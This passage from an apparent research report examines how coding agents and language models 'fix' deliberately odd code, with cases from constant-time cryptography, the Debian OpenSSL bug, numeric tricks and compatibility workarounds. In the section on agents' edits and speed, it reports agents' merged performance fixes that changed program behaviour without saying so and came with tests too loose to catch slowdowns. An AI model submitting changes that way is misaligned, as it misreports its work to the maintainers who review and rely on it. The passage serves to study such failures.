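| Average (geometric mean) of its token probabilities | 62% | 44% |
| Probability of its least likely token | 68% | 78% |

The model favoured the version it had seen when the two were compared by average token likelihood, as the hypothesis would suggest. When they were compared by their least likely token, it favoured the fix whichever version it had seen, and more often when it had seen only the bug. The second result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because the least likely token is the one a rewrite is most likely to lose.

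When Al-Kaswan and colleagues had the models complete each line five times, the models produced the bug more often than the fix, whether they had seen the bug, the fix, both or neither in training. So they can't simply have been repeating lines they had seen. These bugs had got past the programmers who wrote them and sometimes past reviewers, so they probably looked like normal code. The hypothesis is about how common a kind of line is in the training data, but the study recorded only whether each line appeared there.

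The worrying case is deliberately unusual code that fixes a bug but looks stranger than the buggy version. In the sensor example, somebody may have added the `[1:]` after noticing that the averages were wrong. A model that prefers the common form would remove the `[1:]` and bring the bug back.

### Familiar names with new meanings

Early models strongly favoured common code, even where it was wrong. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues took 1,000 Python functions and added a line before each that swapped two built-in names, such as `len` and `print`. After that line, correct code has to call `print` to measure length. Every model that they scored by probability rated the usual version, which was now wrong, as more likely, and in some families the larger models favoured it more strongly. When GPT-4 had to choose between the two versions,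 it was right less than 4% of the time. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a survey of tasks on which larger models do worse, attributes this result to a "strong prior", in which the names' usual meanings override those set in the prompt.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have trouble with similar tests. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked them to work out what programs would do. One version of the rules swapped familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction. Another replaced the operators with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script models rarely encounter. Accuracy reached 90% under the normal rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex. The added complexity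 caused part of that fall, so the changed rules alone had a smaller effect.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help models look past familiar forms. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning did little further harm on the competition tasks from *Inverse Scaling*. But they also asked models trivial counting questions worded like famous paradoxes. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise, perhaps because it had taken the familiar wording as a sign of a hard problem.

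### When developers' choices and instructions conflict with the usual form

A developer's edit is a sign that somebody chose the code deliberately, but models sometimes undo it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) showed models a piece of AI-written code and a developer's first change to it, then asked them to predict the finished version. In 71% of the leading models' errors, the model reversed the developer's change. In one case, the developer had only started to add a comment, and DeepSeek-V3.2 removed it and rewrote the loop below.

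This part of the study used only 15 invented problems. The original code was also in the prompt, so the models may have been copying it instead of following a habit from training. Smaller models that Liang and colleagues trained on real developers' edits changed an average of 1.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 3.5 for the leading models. However, the smaller models sometimes left the code as it was when the developer had only started a larger change.

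Written instructions can partly counter the tendency to rewrite code into more common forms. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, unnecessary changes fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings they tried. For GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the share of code changed beyond the smallest repair fell from about 30% to 16%. But in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, most of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex changed did not need changing, even though it had a similar instruction.

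### Telling this cause apart from action bias

Several experiments could separate action bias from a pull toward common code, but a count of false fixes can't, because both can produce the same patch.

Researchers could give an agent the same request for two correct versions of a function, one written in the common way and one in a rare way. If action bias were the whole cause, the agent would edit both about equally often. If the pull toward common code mattered, it would edit the rare version more often and usually make it more conventional. Researchers could then train the model on many programs that contain the rare form and see whether it edits that form less often.

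Another experiment would ask the model to copy a file of code exactly. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) describes a similar test called Resisting Correction, in which a model has to repeat a text without changing it. Action bias should matter little when the model isn't asked to improve anything, so changes that clustered on the unusual lines would suggest the influence of training on common code.

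A third experiment would give two groups of agents the same repair, with one group making small edits and the other rewriting the whole file. If agents lose unusual code by accident as they write, the group that rewrites the file should lose much more of it. If they decide beforehand that the code is wrong, both groups should lose about the same amount.

How developers protect unusual code would depend on whether an agent changes it deliberately or by accident. Telling the agent that it may leave code alone could stop it from deciding to "fix" an odd line. This would do less to prevent accidental changes, for which keeping edits small and checking every changed line would probably help more.

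## Security code that looks inefficient

Some security code does more work than its result requires. It keeps comparing two values after the answer is certain, wipes memory that nothing will read again, or checks a password for a user who doesn't exist. The extra work hides a secret from someone who can observe the program from outside, but it looks like waste to anyone who considers only its results.

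### How a comparison leaks a secret

Suppose a server checks a 16-byte secret one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker tries all 256 possible values for the first byte and times the server's replies. The reply to the correct guess takes very slightly longer because the server goes on to check the second byte. The attacker keeps that value and repeats the process for each remaining byte.

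This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Without the timing difference, all wrong guesses look alike, and the attacker might need up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). In practice, network delays obscure such small differences, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times. But even 1,000 measurements per guess would take only about four million requests. Some library functions compare eight bytes at once, which makes the attack much harder, but a developer can't count on that.

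Attacks of this general kind date to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that careful timing could recover secret keys from RSA and other encryption systems (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026, *DALC-CT*).

The defence is to compare every byte and decide only at the end. In the programming language C, it might look like this:

```c
int equal(const uint8_t *a, const uint8_t *b) {
    uint8_t diff = 0;
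    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        diff |= a[i] ^ b[i];
    return diff == 0;
}
```

The `^` operator gives zero only when two bytes match, and `|=` records any difference in `diff`. The loop always runs 16 times. An agent asked to tidy this function could reasonably make any of three changes:

- It could replace `diff |= a[i] ^ b[i]` with `if (a[i] != b[i]) return 0`, which most readers would find clearer.
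- It could add `diff == 0` to the loop's condition, so that the loop stops once the answer is certain.
- It could replace the whole function with a call to the standard library, `memcmp(a, b, 16) == 0`.

All three give the right answer for every possible input, and all three can bring the leak back.

### Hidden branches, wiped keys and dummy logins

A program can also leak a secret by choosing what to do next on the basis of it. If one bit of a key decides which of two values to use, the obvious code is `if (bit) return x; else return y;`. The processor may then run different instructions for a 1 than for a 0, and an attacker may be able to detect which. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, give the usual replacement:

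```c
uint32_t mask = create_bitmask(bit);
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

The mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The `&` keeps `x` when the bit is 1 and turns it to zero when the bit is 0, and the reverse happens to `y`. The program does the same arithmetic either way. An agent that worked out what these lines compute would probably tend to replace them with `bit ? x : y`, which is shorter and much easier to read.

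Code that erases a key can look pointless. A function may sign a message, fill the memory that held the key with zeros, and return. Nothing reads that memory again, so by ordinary standards the erasing line is dead code. It is there in case another bug later exposes the program's memory, as the Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL did. Compilers delete writes that nothing reads, so many C libraries offer `explicit_bzero`, an erasing function that the compiler must leave in place. An agent could undo this protection by replacing `explicit_bzero` with the more familiar `memset`. The source would still appear to erase the key, but the compiled program might not.

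Login code may do dummy work for a similar reason. Servers store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash, and checking a password against its hash is slow by design. If the server skips this check when a username doesn't exist, it replies sooner, and an attacker can find out which people have accounts. So the server checks the password against a dummy hash instead:

```python
user = find_user(name)
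stored = user.password_hash if user else DUMMY_HASH
matches = check_password(password, stored)
return user is not None and matches
```

An agent might change the code to return `False` immediately if `user` is missing. This edit removes two odd expressions and skips a slow calculation whenever someone mistypes a name, so a reviewer might welcome it.

### Compilers already undo such code

Compilers were rewriting this kind of code before coding agents existed. They optimize for speed while preserving a program's results, and the C standard doesn't specify how long a calculation should take. Correct source code can therefore compile to a program that leaks secrets through its running time.

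Schneider and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compiled eight well-known encryption libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of the GCC and LLVM compilers at up to seven optimisation settings. They ran the compiled programs in an emulator with different secret keys and held all other randomness fixed. If two runs executed different instructions or used different memory addresses, the key must have caused the difference. To isolate the compiler's effect, they filtered out leaks they knew were already in the source code.

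Of 5,716 compiled programs, 429 (7.5%) contained a branch that depended on the secret, and 368 (6.4%) contained a memory access that did. These leaks appeared in five of the eight libraries, including HACL*, whose developers had mathematically proved that its source was free of them. Not every leak is useful to an attacker, and the study did not test which ones were. Its method can also miss leaks that appear only with rare inputs.

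Many of the leaks arose because the compiler recognised the operation that the odd code performed. One stage of LLVM, called InstCombine, identifies the mask arithmetic above as a choice between two values and replaces it with a `select` instruction. A later stage translates that instruction for the target processor, and on some processors the result is a branch. LLVM began doing this aggressively in version 12, and the number of leaks rose sharply from that version on.

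Some of these changes did not make the program faster. The Botan library combines two numbers with an operation that has no effect when one of them is zero. When compiling for one type of processor, LLVM added a branch to skip the operation in that case, even though the branch takes longer than the operation.

Small edits to the source can also trigger the problem. Schneider and colleagues found one widely copied piece of mask arithmetic that every compiler they tried left intact. When they moved part of it into a separate function, a common refactoring, compilers began to introduce leaks. An agent could therefore keep every operation in a piece of constant-time code and still cause a leak, and a reviewer who knew exactly what the code was for could miss it.

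*Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) describes Clangover, an exploitable leak of this kind in the reference version of ML-KEM, a new key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers. The compiled program branched on each bit of a secret message, though the source did not.

A compiler does less lasting harm than an agent in one respect, because it doesn't change the source. Developers can switch to another compiler version or rewrite the line, and the same version with the same settings will behave the same way each time. When an agent replaces the mask with an `if`, it removes the protection from the source for every compiler and processor.

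Compilers also make agents more likely to rewrite security code, because developers write stranger code to stop compilers from removing its protections. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (Tsoupidi, Troubitsyna and Papadimitratos, 2024) compares three ways to protect a simple comparison. The most readable uses C's `?:` operator, which a compiler may turn back into a branch. Another adds a dummy assignment to the failing case so that both cases take the same time, but the compiler may delete the assignment because nothing uses it. The third, a mask, is the hardest for a compiler to undo, but it also looks the most in need of tidying.

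### The Debian OpenSSL bug

People make false fixes in security code too. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed a line from Debian's copy of OpenSSL to silence a warning. For almost two years, Debian systems generated keys that an attacker could guess.

The warnings came from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors. One such error is using uninitialised memory, which still holds whatever was there before. OpenSSL generated random numbers from a pool of unpredictable data, and its developers sometimes mixed in uninitialised memory on purpose, believing it might help and couldn't hurt. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, calls this mostly "a combination of voodoo and wishful thinking". The practice also flooded anyone testing a program that used OpenSSL with warnings. In April 2006, a user asked Debian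 to clean up the random number generator in a report now filed as Debian's *Bug#363516* (2006).

Valgrind's warnings pointed to two places in one file, and the code in both was `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`. The two lines did very different jobs.

- One was in the function that hands out random numbers. It mixed in whatever happened to be in the caller's memory, and OpenSSL could do without it. The developers had already provided a setting to turn it off, with the comment "purify complains" (Purify is a tool like Valgrind).
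- The other was in the function that adds new data to the pool. It occasionally received uninitialised memory, but all the real randomness also went through it.

On 1 May 2006, the maintainer wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list and suggested commenting out both lines, quoting them without naming the functions they were in. The maintainer added, "But I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator), and asked what people thought.

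Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied that the uninitialised data added "not much" randomness and wrote, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The next day, someone outside the project agreed that leaving out the uninitialised memory would help. Neither seems to have checked which lines the maintainer meant. A reader of Cox's article later pointed out that the first reply may have been about a temporary change for debugging, and Cox agreed that it could be read that way.

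Debian closed the bug report on 14 May 2006. The first vulnerable version reached Debian's development release on 17 September 2006, according to the security advisory by Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months later. Luciano Bello apparently found it by accident. In a chat log posted under Cox's article, he says he had needed a lot of prime numbers, and another commenter explains that Bello kept getting duplicates.

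*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports that after the edit, when a program added data to the pool, OpenSSL mixed in the length of the data but not the data itself. The only unpredictable input left was the process ID, a number that Linux gives to each running program. The Debian Wiki lists 32,767 possible IDs, so OpenSSL could produce only that many streams of random numbers on each of three types of processor, or 98,301 in total. An attacker could generate all the matching keys in advance, in hours or days, and then look up a victim's private key from the public one.

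Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught this bug, because the numbers from any one run still looked perfectly random, even though another computer had a good chance of producing the same ones. The process ID also helped to hide the bug. Without it, every computer would have generated identical keys, and somebody would probably have noticed much sooner.

Fixing the code did not replace the weak keys that the broken version had already generated. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months after the announcement, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start of the survey were still vulnerable. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) reports that many email systems were still signing messages in 2024 with keys from the broken version.

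The uninitialised memory was hardly worth keeping because it added almost no randomness, and Debian could have removed it safely in the places where it entered. According to Cox, one early bug report included a correct fix. Debian caused the harm by silencing the warning at the line where it appeared, because that line also did essential work. An agent asked to clear a list of warnings could easily make the same mistake. It could also get the same bad advice if it asked about the line without explaining what the surrounding function was for.

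### What is known about agents

No published study appears to have measured how often coding agents remove constant-time comparisons, key erasure or dummy work. The evidence so far covers related questions.

Several years ago, models could already write constant-time code when told about the leak. In *ZeroLeak*, Tol and Sunar (2023) asked models to repair a small set of C programs with known leaks and checked each repair with leak-detection tools. GPT-4 repaired 97% of the leaks, and GPT-3.5 repaired 62%. In Philipp's more recent project, agents wrote whole security programs, using timing checks as they worked. A request to tidy a file, by contrast, gives the agent no reason to think about timing and no check that would fail if it introduced a leak.

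Models do worse when they have to notice a security requirement for themselves. *CIPHER* (2026) tested seven widely used models on encryption tasks and found that they often wrote vulnerable code when the prompt didn't mention security. Explicitly asking for secure code helped only a little. The models often met the immediate request but broke a rule the whole program had to follow. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) examined 240 programs by three older models. Only 23.3% compiled, and a specialised checker found vulnerabilities in 57% of those. CodeQL, a general-purpose security scanner, raised only two alarms, both false. Neither study appears to have examined timing, and in both the models wrote new code instead of editing protected code. Still, they suggest that a standard security scan is a poor safeguard for this kind of code.

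If an agent removes a protection, the project's history might not show it clearly. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. A reviewer who reads the commit message "add login rate limit" has no particular reason to check whether the commit also changed a comparison.

### Tools that detect timing leaks

Specialised tools can catch the loss of constant-time behaviour. They differ in whether they measure time, watch the program run or analyse its code.

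| Tool | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| dudect, RTLF | Time many runs on different inputs and test whether the differences are more than chance | Other activity on the computer can hide small leaks |
| ctgrind | Uses Valgrind to follow memory that a developer has marked as secret, and reports accesses that depend on it | Covers only the code that runs during the test |
| Microwalk | Records runs on random inputs and estimates how much they reveal | Needs a separate template for each function |
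| Schneider and colleagues' emulator | Compares instructions and memory addresses under different keys, on six kinds of processor | Can find leaks but can't prove that there are none |
| DALC-CT | Counts 13 kinds of instruction and checks that the totals are the same for different secrets | Misses some effects of the processor's cache and of instructions it runs ahead of time |
| ct-verif, FlowTracker | Analyse the code for branches or memory accesses that depend on secrets | May miss leaks that the compiler adds later |
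| Binsec/Rel | Explores the compiled program's possible paths for pairs of secrets | Can accept some specially constructed programs that leak |

Any of these could catch an early exit that an agent adds to a comparison, although dudect might need a machine running little else. To catch a harmless-looking edit that leads the compiler to add a leak, a team has to test the compiled program on each type of processor it supports.

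Even tools that start from the compiled program can miss leaks if they first translate it into another form. A decompiler, for example, turns a compiled program back into something more like source code. When Arranz-Olmos and colleagues ran one on the compiled Clangover code, it replaced the leaking branch with a safe instruction, so the checker, CT-Verif, correctly found nothing wrong with the translated version. All five decompilers they tested removed some leaks this way.

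Few projects use these tools routinely. Of 11 popular encryption libraries that Tsoupidi and colleagues reviewed, only Botan and Mbed TLS tested timing after compilation. Ordinary applications with a single constant-time comparison in their login code are even less likely to have such a test.

Key erasure and dummy logins need other checks. A timing tool won't detect a key that is still in memory, so somebody has to inspect the compiled code or search the program's memory after the key should have been erased. For a login page, it may be enough to send many wrong passwords for real and invented usernames and compare how long the replies take.

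## Performance code written for bits and hardware

Programmers also write odd code to suit the machine that will run it. They may do arithmetic on the raw bits of a number, leave gaps in a data structure, or keep a term that algebra would cancel. An agent that tidies such code can make the program slower or make it give wrong answers on rare inputs. Ordinary tests sometimes catch the wrong answers but rarely the slowdown.

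### The fast inverse square root

Three-dimensional games constantly need 1/√x, for example to work out how light falls on a surface. In the early 1990s, most processors were much slower at this kind of arithmetic than at arithmetic on whole numbers. The 1999 game *Quake III Arena* therefore used a trick, shown here in slightly shortened form:

```c
float inverse_sqrt(float x) {
    float y = x;
    int32_t i = *(int32_t *) &y;
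    i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
    y = *(float *) &i;
    return y * (1.5f - 0.5f * x * y * y);
}
```

If x is 4, the answer should be 0.5. The function gets there in five steps:

1. It takes the 32 bits that store 4.0 and reads them as a whole number, 1,082,130,432.
2. It shifts the bits one place to the right, which halves the number to 541,065,216.
3. It subtracts the result from `0x5f3759df`, which is 1,597,463,007 in decimal, and gets 1,056,397,791.
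4. It reads the bits of that number as a floating-point value again, which gives about 0.483.
5. It improves this estimate with one step of Newton's method: 0.483 × (1.5 − 2 × 0.483²) ≈ 0.499.

The trick works because the bits of a floating-point number, read as a whole number and divided by 2²³, roughly equal its base-2 logarithm plus 127. For 4, this gives exactly 129, because the logarithm of 4 is 2. The logarithm of 1/√x is −½ times the logarithm of x, so the function halves the number and subtracts it from the constant, which is about 190.43 on this scale and restores the offset of 127. For 4, the result is 190.43 − 64.5 = 125.93, close to 126, which represents the exact answer, 0.5.

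Almost every line looks like a mistake. The third looks like a type error, because a programmer who wants a whole number normally writes `(int) y`, which turns 4.0 into 4. If an agent "corrected" both conversions this way, the function would return about −8 × 10²⁷. The constant has no visible meaning, nobody knows exactly how its inventor chose it, and the original comment beside it is just an expletive. For x = 4, the last line multiplies the estimate by about 1.03, which looks like a fudge factor. Without it, the error would rise from 0.17% to 3.4%, and a test that allowed a 5% error would still pass.

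The third line has a real defect, because the C standard doesn't guarantee that reading memory this way will work. A good repair would copy the bits with `memcpy` and leave the rest unchanged. An agent might instead replace the whole function with `1.0f / sqrtf(x)`, which is clearer and more accurate. Tests of the answer would still pass, but this replacement was about four times slower on the processors of the time.

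### Edits that change the answer

A binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle element and discarding half of the array. Some programmers calculate the middle position as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which looks like a long-winded way to write `(low + high) / 2` but avoids integer overflow. A 32-bit signed integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so if `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.4 billion, their sum wraps around to about −1.7 billion, and the program looks for element number −847 million. The longer version never adds the two, so it correctly gives 1.3 billion.

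*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) says the shorter midpoint calculation, `(low + high) / 2`, was in Java's standard library for about nine years before anyone reported that the sum could overflow. Bloch had written that code himself. A well-known textbook had the same bug in a program that its author had proved correct. Bloch also suggests `(low + high) >>> 1`, which lets the sum wrap around and then treats it as a positive number. The `>>>` looks odd, but an agent that changed it to the more familiar `>>` would bring the bug back. The shorter version is fine in Python, where integers grow as needed.

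Kahan summation adds a long list of numbers more accurately than a plain loop does:

```python
total = 0.0
correction = 0.0
for value in values:
    y = value - correction
    new_total = total + y
    correction = (new_total - total) - y
    total = new_total
```

Computers round after each addition, and the correction records what the rounding lost. In ordinary algebra, the correction is always zero because, as the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's points out, substituting `total + y` for `new_total` makes everything cancel. An agent could reasonably conclude that the variable does nothing and delete it.

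Suppose a computer keeps six digits, the total so far is 10,000.0, and the next two values are 3.14159 and 2.71828. The exact answer is 10,005.85987, which rounds to 10,005.9. A plain loop gets 10,003.1 and then 10,005.8. Kahan's method also gets 10,003.1 at first, but it records the lost 0.04159 and adds it to the next value, so it adds 2.75987 instead of 2.71828 and gets 10,005.9.

An agent could do the same damage without touching the loop by turning on a compiler setting that allows arithmetic to be rearranged as if rounding didn't exist. Replacing the loop with Python's built-in `sum()` is safer than it used to be, because `sum()` uses a similar correction as of version 3.12.

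*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's edit of this general kind to numbagg, a Python statistics library. To speed up a covariance calculation, the agent switched to a formula that reads the data only once. The maintainers merged the change, but the relative error grew to 13% when the values were far from zero. Qi and colleagues don't report whether anyone had chosen the original formula for its accuracy.

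### Edits that change only the speed

A processor copies memory in blocks called cache lines, usually of 64 bytes, and each of its cores keeps its own copies. When one core writes to a line, the others have to reload all of it, even if they only need a different part. The Linux kernel documentation's *False Sharing* explains this problem, which programmers can avoid by adding padding:

```c
struct counters {
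    int64_t first;
    char padding[56];
    int64_t second;
};
```

If one thread updates `first` and another updates `second`, the padding keeps the two fields on different cache lines. The padding looks like waste because nothing reads it and deleting it would shrink the structure from 72 bytes to 16. Deleting it wouldn't change any results, but the threads would slow each other down. Mario (2016), in slides on finding false sharing, reports that a single read can take over 60,000 machine cycles on busy servers with four or more processors.

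The order of fields can matter for the same reason. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe a slowdown in the Linux kernel that occurred because a field that was mostly read shared a cache line with one that was mostly written. The developers fixed it by rearranging the structure. An agent that sorted the fields into a neater order could bring the slowdown back.

Kernel developers also write `if (!test_bit(n)) set_bit(n);`, which sets a bit only if it isn't already set. The check avoids an unnecessary write, so other cores don't have to reload the cache line. It looks pointless because setting a bit twice has no further effect.

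Branch-free selection avoids a different delay. When a processor reaches an `if`, it guesses which way the program will go and starts working ahead, and a wrong guess wastes that work. This C expression picks the smaller of two integers without an `if`:

`y ^ ((x ^ y) & -(x < y))`

Code that computes the minimum of `x` and `y` can use the mask `-(x < y)` to select one of the two values. Code that hides secrets also selects values with masks, but here the only aim is speed. An agent would probably prefer `x < y ? x : y`, which always gives the same answer.

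Whether that edit slows the program depends on the data and the compiler. Processors predict branches well when the data follow a pattern, and many compilers turn the `?:` version into branch-free instructions anyway. But when the predictions are often wrong, the program can slow down a lot. In a sorting task from *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), an agent traced 86.4% of the delay to wrong predictions. After the agent replaced part of the code with a direct calculation, the program ran 1.36 times as fast.

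Each of these edits needs a different check.

| Tempting edit | What it changes | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the midpoint formula | The answer, for very large arrays | A test of the midpoint of 1.2 billion and 1.4 billion |
| Delete Kahan's correction | The last digits of the answer | A sum of 1.0 and ten million copies of 10⁻¹⁶, which a plain loop leaves at 1.0 |
| Remove padding or reorder fields | Speed, with several threads | A benchmark with threads on separate cores |
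| Replace a mask with `?:` | Speed, on unpredictable data | A benchmark on data in random order |
| Replace the fast inverse square root | Speed, on some processors | A benchmark on the processor in question |

The midpoint formula is easy to test if it is in its own function, because the test needs only two numbers. A test of the whole search would need an array of about a billion elements.

### Tricks that no longer help

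Removing an old trick can be the right decision. In 1999, Intel introduced an instruction that estimates 1/√x directly. In a 2009 benchmark on an Intel Core 2 processor, the instruction took 0.85 nanoseconds per number, compared with 3.54 for the *Quake* trick, and was more accurate. The trick is no longer the faster option on such a processor, so replacing it there is not a false fix. However, a compiler may turn `1.0f / sqrtf(x)` into a full square root and a division instead of using that instruction, and a developer would have to time that version separately.

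Memory layouts go out of date too. According to the Linux kernel documentation, programmers used to deliberately put a lock and the data it protects on the same cache line because this was faster on computers with only a few processors. On a machine with hundreds, it can be slower. The documentation also warns that padding uses extra memory and isn't worth adding to rarely used data.

The midpoint formula and Kahan summation should last longer, because they depend on how many digits a number can hold, which a faster processor doesn't change.

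### How agents' edits affect speed

No one appears to have measured how often agents undo deliberate performance code. The closest evidence comes from agents that were trying to make programs faster.

Wang and colleagues gave six models 60 programs, ranging from 18 to 48,000 lines, and asked them to speed up each one without changing its behaviour. Half of the tasks also involved rewriting the code in another language. Of 1,080 runs, 774 passed every behaviour check. But 208 of those 774 made the program slower, and another 237 made no difference distinguishable from noise. When agents edited code in its original language, they preserved behaviour in 86.5% of runs but achieved a clear speedup in only 17.8%.

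Some rewrites made the code much slower. In a TypeScript program, an agent replaced lookups in one continuous block of memory with nested queries. The answers were still right, but the program ran at less than half its original speed. An image parser in C++ became about 30 times slower.

An agent that is only tidying code has even less reason to measure speed. However, Wang and colleagues chose code that took up most of each program's running time, whereas much of the code that agents tidy has little effect on speed. They also note that earlier refactoring benchmarks didn't measure running time, so an agent could pass them with very slow code.

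Human reviewers don't reliably catch the problem either. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 performance fixes that agents had submitted to open-source projects by October 2025, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. The sample was small and included only fixes that were practical to re-run, so these proportions may not hold for agents' fixes in general.

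The tests that came with the fixes were little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where Qi and colleagues could run them on the old code, it passed too. One rejected fix included a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 41 microseconds before the fix, so the code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

People often fail to measure performance too. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes by agents with 1,130 by people. Agents relied on benchmarks less often (46.1% against 57.2%) and on reasoning about the code more often, though the gap in benchmark use had closed by the end of the study in June 2026. Among the changes that came with some evidence, only about half in each group reported a performance figure. Reasoning alone is weak evidence for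 the kinds of code in this section, because the source code doesn't show how well a processor will predict branches or which cores will share a cache line.

Even when agents found improvements, they used to lag far behind experts. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), which also required a project's tests to keep passing, agents reached only 0.23 times the experts' speedup. Newer models may do better.

### Timing the old and new versions

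A benchmark can show whether a trick still helps. The developer builds the code with and without the trick, using the production compiler settings, and runs both versions on the target processor with realistic data. Alternating between the versions keeps a temporary slowdown of the machine from affecting only one of them.

It also helps to time the old version against itself. When Wang and colleagues did this, identical code could appear about 7% faster by chance, so a smaller difference between the old and new versions would mean little without more careful measurement.

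Several kinds of measurement can mislead:

- **The wrong amount of data.** In a Java library, an agent replaced a simple scan with a binary search. Qi and colleagues found that it was 9% slower with four keys but 4.8 times as fast with 600.
- **Too small a part of the program.** GPT-6 Astra measured a roughly 100-fold speedup in a test of a YAML parser, which reads configuration files. On Wang and colleagues' full workloads the speedup was 1.146-fold, just below the 1.157 needed to rule out noise.
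- **Data that hide the benefit.** Sorted data can make branch-free code look useless, because the processor's guesses are nearly always right. A benchmark with one thread makes padding look like pure waste.
- **Too little control over the setup.** Earlier research that Qi and colleagues cite found that changing the order in which a program's parts were linked together could turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. On cloud servers, a 10% slowdown was detectable only if both versions ran on the same machine in random order.

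Agents can use speed measurements if someone supplies them. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra how much faster or slower each attempt had made the program, the model's success rate on 25 tasks rose from 16% in the first round to 40% in the third.

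## Compatibility workarounds and bugs kept on purpose

A developer can check a performance trick by running it on the right machine. Compatibility code is harder to check because it depends on other people's programs, which the developer may not have. A workaround is code that compensates for a fault somewhere else, such as the earlier half-second delay for a payment provider's server. Bug-for-bug compatibility means reproducing a known fault because other programs or files depend on it. For example, browsers send the address of the page a visitor came from in a field called `Referer`, a misspelling that remains because servers everywhere look for it.

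### Hyrum's law

Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, explains why developers keep such faults. As Feathers quotes it in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, the law says that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises. Observable behaviour includes the order of a list, the wording of an error message and the time a reply takes. Wright noticed this while updating Google's core C++ libraries, where even the simplest change could cause failures in some distant system.

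People often write programs by trying things and keeping what works, so they may not know which behaviours the maintainers promised and which are accidents. If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of relying on a particular quirk, there is about a 1% chance that anybody in a group of 100 users relies on it, but among 100,000 users somebody almost certainly does.

Maintainers can drop some quirks, but any quirk may turn out to be one they have to keep. As Feathers points out, they usually learn from user complaints that they have broken compatibility. By then, an agent has normally finished its task.

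### Excel's extra day

Excel stores a date as a number of days, starting with 1 for 1 January 1900. It gives the number 60 to 29 February 1900, a day that didn't exist. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the error began in Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet program, where it made leap years easier to handle. Microsoft copied the error so that people could move worksheets between the two programs.

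Every date after February 1900 therefore has a number that is one too high. For 1 January 2026, the number is 46,023 instead of 46,022. If Microsoft corrected the calendar, Excel would read the 46,023 in an old worksheet as 2 January. Microsoft warns that almost all dates in existing worksheets would shift by a day, that formulas using the day of the week might go wrong, and that Excel's dates would no longer match those of other programs. The only problem with keeping the error is that Excel gives the wrong weekday for dates before 1 March 1900.

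Other programs have to allow for the error too. A Python script that reads Excel's dates might contain this line:

```python
day = date(1899, 12, 30) + timedelta(days=n)
```

If day 1 is 1 January 1900, day 0 should be 31 December 1899, so an agent could easily mistakenly change a base date of 30 December 1899 to 31 December. Every date after February 1900 would then be a day late.

The original reason for the error disappeared long ago with Lotus 1-2-3. But many worksheets created since then contain dates that depend on the error, so it is still worth keeping.

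### Windows workarounds for single programs

Raymond Chen (2016), in *Getting MS-DOS games to run on Windows 95*, describes a game that crashed when the player reached the fifth city. The game requested more memory in each city and recorded every block in a table with 64 places. Under MS-DOS, the memory driver refused the 65th request by default, so the table never overflowed. Windows 95 granted the request, and the game wrote past the end of the table, overwrote an important memory address, and soon began copying data to random places. The solution was to limit the game to 64 blocks.

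Such a limit looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know about the game. An agent that removed it as an apparent improvement to Windows would make the game crash again.

SimCity apparently needed a workaround as well. Time Extension (2022) quotes a second-hand account by the programmer Joel Spolsky, who writes that the game read memory it had just freed. This was harmless on Windows 3.x but stopped the game from working on test versions of Windows 95. Microsoft added code that checked whether SimCity was running and, if so, delayed freeing the memory.

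Later versions of Windows include a recompiled copy of the Windows 95 memory manager for old programs that work only with that one, according to Microsoft's *A Trip Down Memory Lane with EmulateHeap*. Some of these programs write beyond the memory they requested, without crashing, because Windows 95 happened to leave the next part unused. To an agent cleaning up this code, the copy would look like an obsolete duplicate of a working component, with newer features switched off.

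### A faster memcpy

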